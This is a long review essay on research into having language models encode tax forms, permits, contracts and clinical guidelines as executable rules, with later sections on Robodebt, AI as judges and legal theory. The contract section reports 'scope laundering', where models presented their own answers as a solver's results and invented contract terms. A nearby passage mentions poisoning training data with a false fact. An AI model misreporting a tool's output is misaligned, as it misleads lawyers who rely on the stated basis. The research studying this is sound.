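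The columns also appear to cover different sets of returns. The test set has 51 returns, but a score of 17.5% matches 7 out of 40 and no whole number out of 51. All the scores for 2025 programs fit a total of 40, the scores without a program fit 50, and only the 2024 scores fit 51. This probably doesn't account for the main result. If GPT-6 got 33 of 50 returns right by itself, and the 40 left out ten that it got wrong, it would still have scored only 82.5% on those 40. More lenient scoring narrows the gap to 78% against 100%.

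The test was also slightly less independent than it sounds, because one repair prompt tells the model that the reference code often rounds to whole dollars only when a return comes from TaxCalcBench. The prompt reveals no answers, but it fits the programs to the test's conventions.

Even a perfect score on 51 returns doesn't prove that a program is equivalent to the instructions. The 2024 test returns exercised only 73% of the branches in the code. Han and colleagues took 50 cells written by Claude Opus 5.5 and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to prove each one equivalent to a reference version for every possible input. It proved 43 equivalent and found counterexamples for the other seven. Opus was wrong in six of these. Its code for a Virginia form looked for the spouse's birth date under "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data was "SpouseDOB:", with a colon, so the program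 never counted a spouse as 65 or older. In the seventh case, the reference was wrong because it gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

Forms are also unusually easy legal texts, because officials have already reduced the statute, regulations and guidance to steps that an ordinary taxpayer can follow. Han and colleagues chose forms for this reason, and acknowledge that forms carry less legal authority than the statutes behind them. A form can have a line for the amount of an exclusion even if it has no steps for deciding whether a home seller's circumstances were "unforeseen". The 100% therefore applies to encoding law that officials have already interpreted.

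### Permits and benefits

Graus had GPT-5.1 recreate the Dutch government's 95 decision models for environmental permits from the relevant articles of law and one example of a finished model. In some runs Graus also supplied the inputs and outputs that the experts had chosen, such as whether a turbine's rotor is more than two metres across. This raised a measure of structural similarity to the experts' versions by 37% for the models that determine which rules apply and by 54% for those that check applications. Labelling the actors and actions in the legal text helped much less.

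Graus then ran 58 of the decision models on every combination of inputs, a total of 13,080. On average, the generated versions gave the same answer as the experts' versions in 51–53% of cases, even with the inputs and outputs supplied. The figure was about 60% for the models that check applications, but these only answer yes or no, so guessing would get about half right. The comparison is strict because it gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. Graus had also turned off the language model's step-by-step reasoning and gave it no chance to fix its mistakes, so the difficulty of the law isn't the only reason these results differ from the tax results.

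In a third of the 58 cases, at least one of GPT-5.1's five attempts matched the experts' version completely, but nobody could have identified a correct attempt without the experts' version. Comparing structure wouldn't have been a reliable test either. One generated model, about wind-turbine noise, closely resembled the original but gave the same answer only 30% of the time. Another, about alarm systems, looked quite different but always gave the same answer, because the steps it left out had no effect.

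Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, had to judge the generated code by how closely it resembled code written by people. They collected 591 provisions of French law on taxes, benefits and inheritance that people had already encoded in the programming language Catala. GPT-4.1 had probably never seen Catala, and without examples only 2% of its code was grammatical. With 16 examples from similar provisions, the share rose to 89%, and a smaller model they trained on Catala reached 93%.

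They scored the code mainly on how closely it resembled the human version, and did not test whether it calculated the right benefits. Available tests were scarce and covered only whole programs. Scoring by resemblance penalises harmless differences, such as writing "on or before 30 April" instead of "before 1 May", and can hide serious errors. In one case the model found the right amount, €8.70, but attached the wrong dates, which weren't in the text it had received. In another it left out an exception that began "except in the case of" and added a date condition of its own. Lorenzo and colleagues don't think anyone should use such code unedited, but they suggest it could save time for the lawyer and programmer who write Catala together.

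### What contracts leave unsaid

A model can also fail because the text doesn't contain everything the conclusion needs. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with ContractNLI, a collection of real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a possible conclusion, labelled by whether the passage supports the conclusion, contradicts it or leaves it open. The original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, but Wang and colleagues relabelled a sample by strict logic, under which a passage supports a conclusion only if the conclusion can't be false while the passage is true.

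One agreement covers any information that a party discloses, in whatever form. Does it cover something said aloud? In simplified form, the logic is:

- Agreement: for every *x*, if *x* is disclosed, *x* is covered.
- Conclusion: for every *x*, if someone says *x* aloud to the other party, *x* is covered.

A solver looks for a situation in which the first line is true and the second is false. It finds one in which somebody says *x* aloud but *x* isn't "disclosed". To rule this out, the encoder has to add that telling someone something counts as disclosing it. Most lawyers would take this for granted, but it isn't written in the contract, so Wang and colleagues labelled the conclusion undetermined.

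Relabeling moved 71 examples from entailed to undetermined and 18 from contradicted to undetermined, and changed 20 other labels. The paper gives the sample size as 400 in one place, but its totals add up to 500, so the share of labels that changed is either 27% or 22%. Applying strict logic still required judgment. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels (kappa 0.63), and they mostly disagreed about whether a conclusion follows from the text alone or needs something beyond it.

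Five language models then took the same test in several ways. They classified each example by reading the text. They also translated each example into logical formulas and predicted what the solver Z3 would return. Separately, the researchers ran Z3 on the formulas. The last column shows how often the model's code was still unusable after three attempts to fix it.

| Model | Correct from the text | Correct by the model's account of the formulas | Correct when the solver ran | Unusable code |
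|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Always answering "undetermined" would have scored 48%, and for three of the models, using the solver was no real improvement on that. The solver draws its conclusions correctly, but they depend on the formulas it is given. Unusable code counted as wrong, and the solver's score fell as the share of such code rose. Stronger models would probably write less of it, but they would still have to decide which assumptions to add. The models were told to write out assumptions, and they sometimes invented them. One translation of a clause requiring each party to return materials on request added permissions and obligations lasting beyond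 the end of the contract, neither of which was in the clause.

The gap between the two middle columns has a more worrying cause, which is that the models often presented a definite answer as the solver's when running the solver would have left the question undetermined. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". It happened in 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS and 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen excluding unusable code. These answers may well be right. Claude's own account was correct more often than the solver's result, presumably because the model could fill gaps in its formulas from its general understanding of contracts. But a lawyer who reads that a solver has confirmed a conclusion will think it follows from the written terms, and may not look for the assumption it depends on. Software can prevent this fairly easily by running the solver and showing its actual output.

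Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle an undetermined case, then asking a lawyer about them. For the agreement above, the question would be whether saying something aloud counts as disclosing it. They haven't tested this, but it would give the lawyer a short, answerable question instead of a page of formulas to check.

### Clinical guidelines

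Gupta and colleagues used a language model to translate NICE's guidance into formal rules. Three clinicians rated each rule, with an English rendering beside the code, and agreed with one another fairly well (kappas between 0.72 and 0.86). For lung cancer, they judged 54.8% of the translations completely correct, even though guideline recommendations already look like conditions and actions. When the model wrote the rules in one step instead of three, they judged 58.2% completely correct, a difference that could be due to chance.

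The results for pancreatic cancer were better, but the six worked examples in the prompt came from the pancreatic cancer guidance. They included the recommendation about weight loss and CT scans, which the paper also uses to illustrate what the clinicians rated. The lung cancer figure is therefore a fairer guide to how well the method would work on a new guideline.

Most of the faulty rules left something out. The model dropped the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needs surveillance without saying for which disease. It rarely invented content. It also had trouble with sequences. Given an instruction to offer a scan *before* draining the bile duct, it never represented the draining as a separate procedure. Some statements produced no rule at all, which is arguably correct for "Every cancer alliance should have a system of rapid access to PET-CT scanning", since it is addressed to organisations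 and mentions no patient.

The clinicians rated whether the rules matched the text. When the researchers ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions that oncologists had based on real cases, a model also had to extract the facts from each description. Most of the errors came from that step.

Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, worked on a much larger scale, in order to produce training data for a medical model. They started with 841 American guideline documents, from which a language model extracted 4,750 possible recommendations. Software and language models then filtered these in stages:

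| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Possible recommendations | 4,750 |
| Usable recommendations, with a clear condition and action | 3,796 |
| Decision trees that passed a check by a language model | 2,800 |
| Working Python functions | 2,793 |

Only seven trees failed to become working functions, so producing code that runs is a small part of the difficulty. The 59% that survived doesn't measure how much of a guideline a computer can execute, because the filters also removed near-duplicates. It also doesn't show how many of the functions are faithful to the guideline. The final check compared each function with its decision tree, and a language model had judged whether the tree was complete and clear and whether the guideline supported its variables. If that model misread an exception in the same way as the model that wrote the tree, the function would pass every check. Some errors may be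 tolerable in training data, where they do limited harm, but a hospital couldn't rely on these functions for prescribing.

### Translating the code back

A round-trip check is a common way to test faithfulness without a reference answer. A language model describes the code in ordinary language, and a model or a person compares the description with the original text. Han and colleagues include one prompt for describing in plain English what a cell computes, and another for checking whether that description and the official instruction describe the same computation. If they don't, the model that repairs the code receives an explanation of the difference.

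This should work well for omissions like those in the NICE rules. If the code leaves out "urgent", an accurate description will leave it out too, and the difference is easy to see, even for someone who can't read code.

Other errors can easily go unnoticed when a model describes the code in English. A model asked to describe the Virginia code would probably overlook the missing colon and write that the code counts an exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over, because that is plainly what the code is for. English can also blur a distinction that is exact in the code. The prompt with the mistaken age limit glosses "X > 60" as "over the age of 60", which a reader could easily take to mean "aged 60 and over".

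Ambiguous sources cause a different problem. The exceptions in Article 5 of the AI Act have two plausible readings, and translating code for either one back into plain language would produce a reasonable paraphrase of the text. A stricter round trip translates that description into code again and uses a solver to compare the two versions of the code. This would detect a model that switches between readings, but not one that uses the same reading each time.

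A round trip also can't settle which unstated assumptions are acceptable. Suppose the code for the confidentiality agreement includes the rule that saying something aloud discloses it. The description will then contain a sentence that the contract doesn't. A strict comparison would reject this harmless addition, while a lenient one might also accept the invented obligations that outlast the contract. Wang and colleagues note that recent work by Daneshvar Amrollahi and others uses round trips to detect when a translation has drifted from its source, but doesn't address which assumptions are justified.

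### Where the right answers come from

The tax project succeeded largely because it had answers to test against. Developers and accountants had worked out complete returns, with a value for every cell, so the system could detect mistakes and often locate them. GPT-6 wrote the 2024 programs correctly in one pass, but without those returns nobody would have known that the programs were right. Graus also had good answers, in the experts' decision models, but used them only to score the results. Feeding the failed cases back to the language model might have raised the scores considerably.

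Most statutes and guidelines have no such set of answers. Comparing several models' encodings, as in the study of nine models and ten EU provisions, can find cases where the encodings disagree, but somebody still has to decide those cases. Reading the rules one by one, as the three clinicians did, is slower than running tests, and readers can miss what a test would catch. For some contract clauses, even trained annotators disagree on the answer.

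An organisation that wants a model to encode its rules might therefore do best to spend its experts' time deciding sample cases before anyone generates code. It should keep some back for a final test, as Han and colleagues did, and have a second expert check the answers, since even their reference code had a $200,000 mistake. The cases should include exceptions, missing data and values that fall exactly on a threshold, such as a patient aged exactly 60 for the rule about CT scans.

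## Who decides whether the facts fit the terms of a rule?

When Gupta and colleagues ran their encoded cancer rules on 20 patient descriptions, most errors came from reading the descriptions. Encoding a rule does not determine whether the facts of a case fit its terms. A tax program needs input on whether a house was the seller's principal residence, and a prescribing program needs input on whether a patient's heart failure is severe. A programmer can break these questions into smaller ones, such as how many nights the seller slept in the house, but a person or a database still has to supply the answers.

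### How small errors add up

Suppose that a benefit has five conditions, and that an official classifies each one correctly 97% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting all five right is

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86,

so about one case in seven contains a mistake, however sound the program's inference is. With ten conditions the chance falls to 74%. To get all five right in 95% of cases, the official would have to be right about 99% of the time on each.

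Not every mistake changes the result. If claimants must meet all five conditions, any mistake about an eligible person leads to a refusal, so 14% of eligible people lose the benefit. Someone who fails exactly one condition gets it only if the official misjudges that condition and no other, which happens 0.03 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 2.7% of the time. If meeting any one condition were enough, the imbalance would be reversed, and most mistakes would favour claimants.

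In practice, mistakes are often correlated. A program that relies on a false assumption applies it to every claimant, whereas an official's slips affect claimants more or less at random.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover overpaid benefits. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog post, reproduces the overview of a July 2023 report on the scheme by a royal commission, a type of public inquiry. The Department of Human Services compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. It had done this for years, but before Robodebt a mismatch only prompted an official to examine the file and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. Officials reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

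Under Robodebt, people received a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. It then calculated a debt for each fortnight in which the averaged income would have reduced the benefit. But the Social Security Act bases these benefits on what a person actually earns in each fortnight.

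Take someone who earned $800 a fortnight from July to December 2011, lost the job, and lived on Newstart, the unemployment benefit of the time, from January to June 2012. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the employer reported $10,400 for the year, or $400 for each of its 26 fortnights. The Department of Social Services' *Historical unemployment (including JSP), sickness benefit & SA income test* sets out how earnings affected Newstart in those years. The first $62 a fortnight made no difference, each dollar from $62 to $250 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $250 reduced it by 60 cents. Ignoring other adjustments, an income of $400 therefore reduces the benefit by

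0.50 × (250 − 62) + 0.60 × (400 − 250) = $184.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $800 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $400 | $400 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | $0 |
| Reduction after averaging | No benefit claimed | $184 |

Over 13 fortnights this produces a debt of $2,392, which the scheme's 10% penalty raises to $2,631.20, even though the person declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

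Deanna Amato's case was much like this. She worked full-time for the first half of the tax year and then claimed a student benefit, according to her evidence, which Peter Whiteford quotes on the tax-policy blog Austaxpolicy. The New Daily's *Centrelink clears robo-debt in legal case* (2019) reports that the department recalculated her $2,754 debt as $1.48 after she went to court. Her pattern of work wasn't unusual. Whiteford, who analysed benefit data for the Royal Commission, found that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% on youth payments, about 5% on Newstart and 5–10% on parenting payments had a stable income throughout the year.

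The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and later agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2026 that adds $475 million in compensation.

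The arithmetic in the worked example is correct, but the debt is false because the person didn't earn $400 in any fortnight. The software also had ordinary bugs that played no part in this example. It sometimes deleted declared income, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. The same arithmetic could have been lawful if Parliament had based the benefit on average income. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount over the same period.

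Robodebt also treated a failure to reply as evidence. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and some letters presumably went to addresses that people had left years before. The scheme didn't separate "not proved" from "proved false", a distinction Sergot's team had needed for the rule about abandoned babies. Even people who logged in and confirmed their annual total got no warning that the system would average it.

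An official review missed all this. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the scheme's business rules matched the law and that its debts were accurate "based on the available information". The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends making the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. Such access might well have exposed the averaging, though an expert would also have needed to know how irregular the incomes were.

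### Missing diagnoses

Faulty data led Robodebt to demand money from people who owed nothing. In medicine, faulty data often stops a warning from appearing. The 40 prescribing rules that Price and colleagues tested in Canadian practices relied on a coded list of each patient's problems. Every entry was properly coded, but there were very few of them. Only 12.3% of recently seen patients in the practices with alerts, and 3.5% in the others, had any problem recorded in the past year. The researchers also checked whether patients on certain drugs had the matching disease on their list.

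| Patients taking | Disease expected on the list | Listed, practices with alerts | Listed, other practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiotropium | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 48.1% | 72.7% |
| Levothyroxine | Underactive thyroid | 22.7% | 24.3% |
| Gout drugs | Gout | 8.4% | 12.2% |

If these patients are typical, a rule against giving some drug to people with gout would miss about nine in ten of them. About a fifth of prescriptions were also written as free text without a code. These gaps help to explain why the software flagged far fewer prescriptions as potentially inappropriate than the roughly 20% found in earlier research, though different rules and settings may also have contributed.

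A doctor who sees a gout drug in the record will usually assume the patient has gout. A programmer could add the same assumption as a rule, which would fill in many missing diagnoses. But some of these drugs also treat other conditions, such as kidney stones, so the software should show which diagnoses it inferred and let the doctor correct them.

### Models that read and rules that decide

Language models can read the free text that older software had to ignore. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose using language models to read this text and a conventional program to apply the guideline. In their system MedDEx, a model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with fixed fields. The program applies the guideline to the form, and the model then writes a treatment plan using the part of the guideline that the program selected.

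One test compared the program with a model at choosing which of nine treatment scenarios applied to each of 1,000 lung cancer cases. Both received the same completed form and the correct cancer stage.

| Who chose the scenario | Exact agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| Model, given a list of scenarios | 38.3% |
| Model, also given the guideline's entry rules | 59.5% |
| Model, also told to reason step by step | 58.3% |
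| Model, also given nine worked examples | 35.4% |
| Rule-based program | 79.9% |

Since the inputs were identical, the 20-point gap between the program and the best model result must come from how they applied the rules. The program's own 20% shortfall is harder to interpret because the reference answers came from a keyword search of plans that clinicians had written. Some disagreements may have arisen because a clinician departed from the guideline or the search extracted the wrong answer from the plan.

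The program did much worse with poor inputs. When the system had to work out the cancer's stage as well, agreement was 67.0%. When the researchers replaced the form with a free-text summary and a stage predicted by the model, agreement fell to 24.7%, although the rules hadn't changed.

Staging shows how errors compound. A stage combines the size and spread of the tumour (T), the lymph nodes affected (N) and whether the cancer has reached other organs (M). The best version of MedDEx got all three exactly right in only 31.9% of cases, as expected if it got each right 68% of the time and the errors were independent. However, many of these errors seem to have been harmless. In one test, removing the stage calculation from the program reduced exact staging from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement on the final treatment plan fell by only 1.3 points, presumably because the patient usually stayed in the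 same scenario.

All the models in these tests were small, with seven or eight billion parameters, and a leading model would surely apply the guideline better. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, MedDEx's advantage over the best alternative was less than half a point. But in the tax results, a program also helped a much stronger model, as GPT-6 did far better through a program it had written than by itself. The form also lets a doctor compare it with the record before the program uses it.

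A legal version would use one model to identify the factors in a case and a formal model of precedent to apply them. Detectors can already pick out trade-secret factors in short, controlled passages. Morgan Gray, Jaromir Savelka and colleagues have also trained models to find factors in American court opinions about drug searches of cars, such as a driver's nervousness or odd travel plans. This is easier than deciding from the testimony whether the driver was nervous, because an opinion records the facts as a judge found them.

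### Models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision consistent with precedent. Like law students, the model was strongly affected by precedent but not by sympathy. The federal judges were affected by sympathy but not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to decide more like the judges.

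They then used a case about which state's law should govern a dispute. Some versions required the court to apply a rule, and others a standard. The judges followed the law more often under the rule, though the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they made errors under both. The model followed the law every time. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture on these experiments in which Posner suggested that this consistency may also be a weakness, and asked whether anyone would want law students as judges.

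These are impressive results for inference, but they are weaker evidence about fact classification. The case materials set out the facts in writing, and the researchers could score compliance under the standard only because they had a view of which answer the law required. A standard such as safe driving often doesn't provide a required answer. It is also unclear whether the judges' sympathy was a bias or a sense that the legal result would be unjust. Most people would want a court to excuse a driver for speeding to hospital with a sick friend, even though that also departs from the rule.

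### What readers take a word to mean

Posner gives the example of a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The facts weren't in doubt, so the only question was whether the word covered them. Courts often answer such questions by asking how an ordinary reader would understand the word, and researchers can test that.

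Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, studied 180 real disputes in which a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning of a text and preferred one interpretive canon, or rule of thumb, to another. For example, one canon limits "other vehicles" in "cars, trucks and other vehicles" to things like cars and trucks, while a dictionary definition might include bicycles. Martínez asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people how they read the disputed words. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases. Lawyers who were paid for accuracy predicted the majority's reading about as often as the courts had chosen it. Leading AI models did as well as the judges but no better, even after Martínez controlled for whether a model knew the case.

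That is fairly strong evidence that models can estimate how people read a contested phrase. These were litigated disputes, so agreement is probably higher on everyday cases that never reach a court. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, investigates whether models can also predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. If they can, the method would extend from the meaning of words to legal standards.

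Some lawyers object to using models this way at all. Pruss and Allen's *Against AI Jurisprudence* criticises the idea that a model's output is empirical evidence that can make judging more objective. At a panel discussion reported by Harvard Law School, one speaker cited Google research showing that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. A party to a large insurance dispute would have a motive to try. A survey is harder to corrupt this way, so a court could use one to check the model's answer when a lot of money is at stake.

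### When the experts disagree

A model can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still be wrong, although researchers often call such a model accurate. Suppose 75% of readers think a trampoline counts as landscaping under a policy and 25% don't. Two readers picked at random will agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a random reader 75% of the time, so it will seem better than a person even if the majority has overlooked something in the policy.

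A model could instead give a probability. Its probabilities are calibrated if, for example, the answer turns out to be yes in 75% of the cases to which it gives 75%. This works well when something later settles the question, as a biopsy does for a suspected cancer. No test settles whether symptoms were "severe", so the probability has to be about something else, such as how many doctors would call them severe or what a court would decide. Calibration applies to groups of cases, so a perfectly calibrated model can still distinguish poorly between individual patients.

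Legal proof is also hard to express in probabilities. Suppose a claimant must show that a driver was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury, and that each is 70% likely, independently of the other. Courts usually ask whether each element is more likely than not, so the claimant would win. A program that multiplied the two probabilities would get 49% and reject the claim. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen drew attention to this puzzle in 1977, and legal scholars still disagree about how to resolve it, so a programmer who multiplies the probabilities is taking a side in that dispute.

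The required level of proof also depends on the purpose. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found on the balance of probabilities that two officials had acted corruptly over Robodebt, but didn't refer them for prosecution because there wasn't enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Some of the officials' admissions can't be used in a criminal trial. The same events can therefore count as proved in one proceeding and not in another, which a database with a single yes-or-no field for "misled the Ombudsman" couldn't represent.

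The law usually solves this by giving someone the authority to decide. A tribunal's finding that a house was a principal residence stands unless a higher body overturns it, even if many experts would have decided otherwise. Medicine has fewer such authorities, although patients come close to being the authority on how severe their own pain is. Authority works only if others respect it. Members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside a number of Robodebts because averaging income couldn't prove what a person had earned. The department corrected those cases but otherwise carried on as before, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level.

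These approaches can work together. A model could classify the cases on which nearly everyone would agree and use its probabilities to identify the rest, which an official or a judge would decide. Where to draw that line depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false debt, for example, harms someone on benefits more than a missed debt harms a government. In the closest cases, the model may be at least as accurate as the person who decides instead. Posner would still choose the person, saying "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

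## Is any of this judgment impossible to specify in principle?

Posner's preference for a human in the closest cases is a view about who should decide them, and someone could hold it even if a machine decided them equally well. Arguments that professional judgment is beyond formal specification often mix three different claims:

- No computer could make the judgment.
- Nobody could write the judgment down as rules that people can read and check.
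- Nobody should fix the judgment in advance, even if they could.

The best-known arguments come from philosophy, legal theory and early AI research. Most of them support something narrower than their readers tend to conclude.

### New facts and old words

Waismann's argument for open texture is about descriptive words. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote its main example, in which someone goes next door to check that a cat is there. The animal looks like a cat and purrs, but later it grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a strange cat or a new species, because people never needed to settle that. Even with "gold", which chemists could define by its spectrum, it would be unclear whether the word applied to a substance that passed every test for gold but also gave off a new kind of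 radiation.

Waismann distinguished this from vagueness. A drafter can make a vague word like "tall" precise by choosing a height, such as 1.835 metres, but can't close a gap in advance without knowing where it will appear. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that gaps often appear when an assumption behind a word fails. For example, people could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child, so "mother" needed no further definition. "Death" has a similar history. Before ventilators, people whose brains had stopped working soon stopped breathing too. Ventilators separated the two, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating the permanent loss of brain function as death.

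One objection is that scientific words refer to whatever has the right underlying nature. On this view, which owes much to the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, anything with gold's atomic number is gold, and scientists would discover whether the strange substance is gold, not decide it. That may be right about gold, but it helps little with "vehicle" or "residence", because the things these words cover don't share an underlying nature. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for a different reason, that he seems to think only definitions draw boundaries.

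Even if Waismann is right that no definition is guaranteed to cover every future case, uncovered cases may be rare, and counts of vague words can't show otherwise. People face the same problem, since a judge confronted with the gigantic cat would also have to make a choice. People can then extend the old word or coin new ones, such as "gestational mother", and a programmer can encode the result. Someone therefore has to keep revising the specification, but Waismann's argument gives no reason to think a computer couldn't apply it.

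*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) argues that logic alone can't settle the debatable cases at the edge of a rule. A judge can't deduce that a ban on vehicles covers a toy car, because the deduction would need the premise that a toy car is a vehicle, which is the point in dispute. Someone must take responsibility for deciding it. Hart didn't think this made the decision irrational, and suggested that judges rely on some idea of what the law ought to be.

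Precedent can supply some of the missing premises. *Closing the Loop* uses Horty's theory to argue that open texture shrinks as courts decide more cases. Suppose a court has held that a moped is a vehicle because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A motorised scooter that is just as dangerous must then count as a vehicle, while a child's tricycle must not. An ambulance involves a reason that no court has weighed, so the next court can decide either way.

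This works well for situations that recur, as long as the precedents stand. *Closing the Loop* itself mentions a dispute over whether a dredge was a "vessel". An appeals court treated the question as settled by an earlier decision about a similar platform, but the US Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel.

### Rules for applying rules

If a rule is unclear, a drafter can add a second rule about how to apply it. Immanuel Kant observed that applying the second rule also takes judgment, so adding a third leaves the same problem. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes a more radical doubt from Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953), that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because any action can be made to fit the rule under some interpretation.

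Kripke's 1982 reading of Wittgenstein illustrates the doubt with arithmetic. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and define an operation "quus" as follows:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

A person asked for 68 + 57 would normally answer 125, but every sum they have ever done fits another rule, "quus", equally well, and quus gives 5. Explaining addition as counting two heaps together doesn't help, because "counting" could have an equally odd meaning. Kripke concluded that no fact about the person alone settles which rule they were following, and that talk of correct answers depends on agreement within a community. Many philosophers think Kripke misreads Wittgenstein, who went on to call the paradox a misunderstanding and held that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it.

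*Metis AI* concludes from Wittgenstein's passage and from Hart that AI will struggle with vague or contested norms, because it needs operational definitions and these are hard to give for such norms. But the regress applies to addition as much as to the word "vehicle", and calculators still add correctly. Language models also work without operational definitions. In Martínez's study of real legal disputes, the models were about as good as judges at predicting how most people read the contested words.

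The regress does show that a written rule depends on shared habits of reading that the text doesn't contain. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues the same about the written principles that developers use to guide AI models, but adds that interpreters of those principles don't have unlimited discretion. As a practical response, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes using software to rewrite a rule until simulated interpreters disagree less about it. That could make a rule more predictable, though interpreters can all agree on a bad reading.

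### When clear words give a bad result

Hart thought the ban on vehicles in the park was at least clear about ordinary cars. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. Ordinary cars are easy only because we can see that any likely purpose, such as quiet or safety, would exclude them. Fuller asked whether Hart's core of clear cases would include a working military truck that some residents want to put on a pedestal there as a war memorial.

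Fuller's other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asks whether a judge who fined the second man and released the first would be unfaithful to the law.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers Fuller's station example better than his truck example because the first man in the station was plainly asleep. Some people might say that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. Schauer also argues that both examples depend on words having a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. If the memorial were a bed of poppies, nobody would think the ban on vehicles applied. In the station example, the language is clear but the result is still bad, which is a failure of adequacy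 that a better definition of "sleep" wouldn't fix.

The most famous real case of this kind is *Riggs v. Palmer*, from 1889. Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in a will. The majority and the dissent agreed that New York's statute on wills, read literally, gave Palmer the property, but the court refused to let him have it. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, used the case to argue that law contains principles as well as rules. A valid rule settles any case it covers, while other considerations can outweigh a principle, such as that nobody should profit from their own wrong. The law does sometimes let people profit from a wrong. For example, someone who trespasses across a neighbour's land for long enough can gain a right to keep crossing it.

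Dworkin doubted that anyone could combine all these principles into a single rule, because they are numerous and controversial and their weights change. This makes a complete specification hard to write, but it is a weaker reason to think that no machine could weigh principles. Dworkin believed that even hard cases usually have right answers, and Grabmair's program has learned weights for the values behind trade-secret law. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares Dworkin's theory with Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a list of written principles. Such a model balances the principles without anyone assigning them numerical weights. However, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that different models trained on the same list may behave quite differently, in which case the list doesn't fully specify their behavior.

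A legislature can avoid much of this by choosing a closed definition and accepting some bad results. Schauer argues that such results are unavoidable if judges, officials and police officers are not allowed to rewrite a rule whenever they think they can improve it. A minimum voting age of 18 excludes some well-informed 17-year-olds, but few people would want an official to assess each voter's maturity. Age is easy to check, and maturity assessments would invite abuse.

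This defence is weaker in medicine. A patient harmed by a rigid prescribing rule gains little from knowing that the hospital treated everyone consistently. Doctors can have good reasons to follow a rule strictly, for instance because the exceptions they make are usually mistakes, but those reasons depend on evidence that the rule gives better results.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

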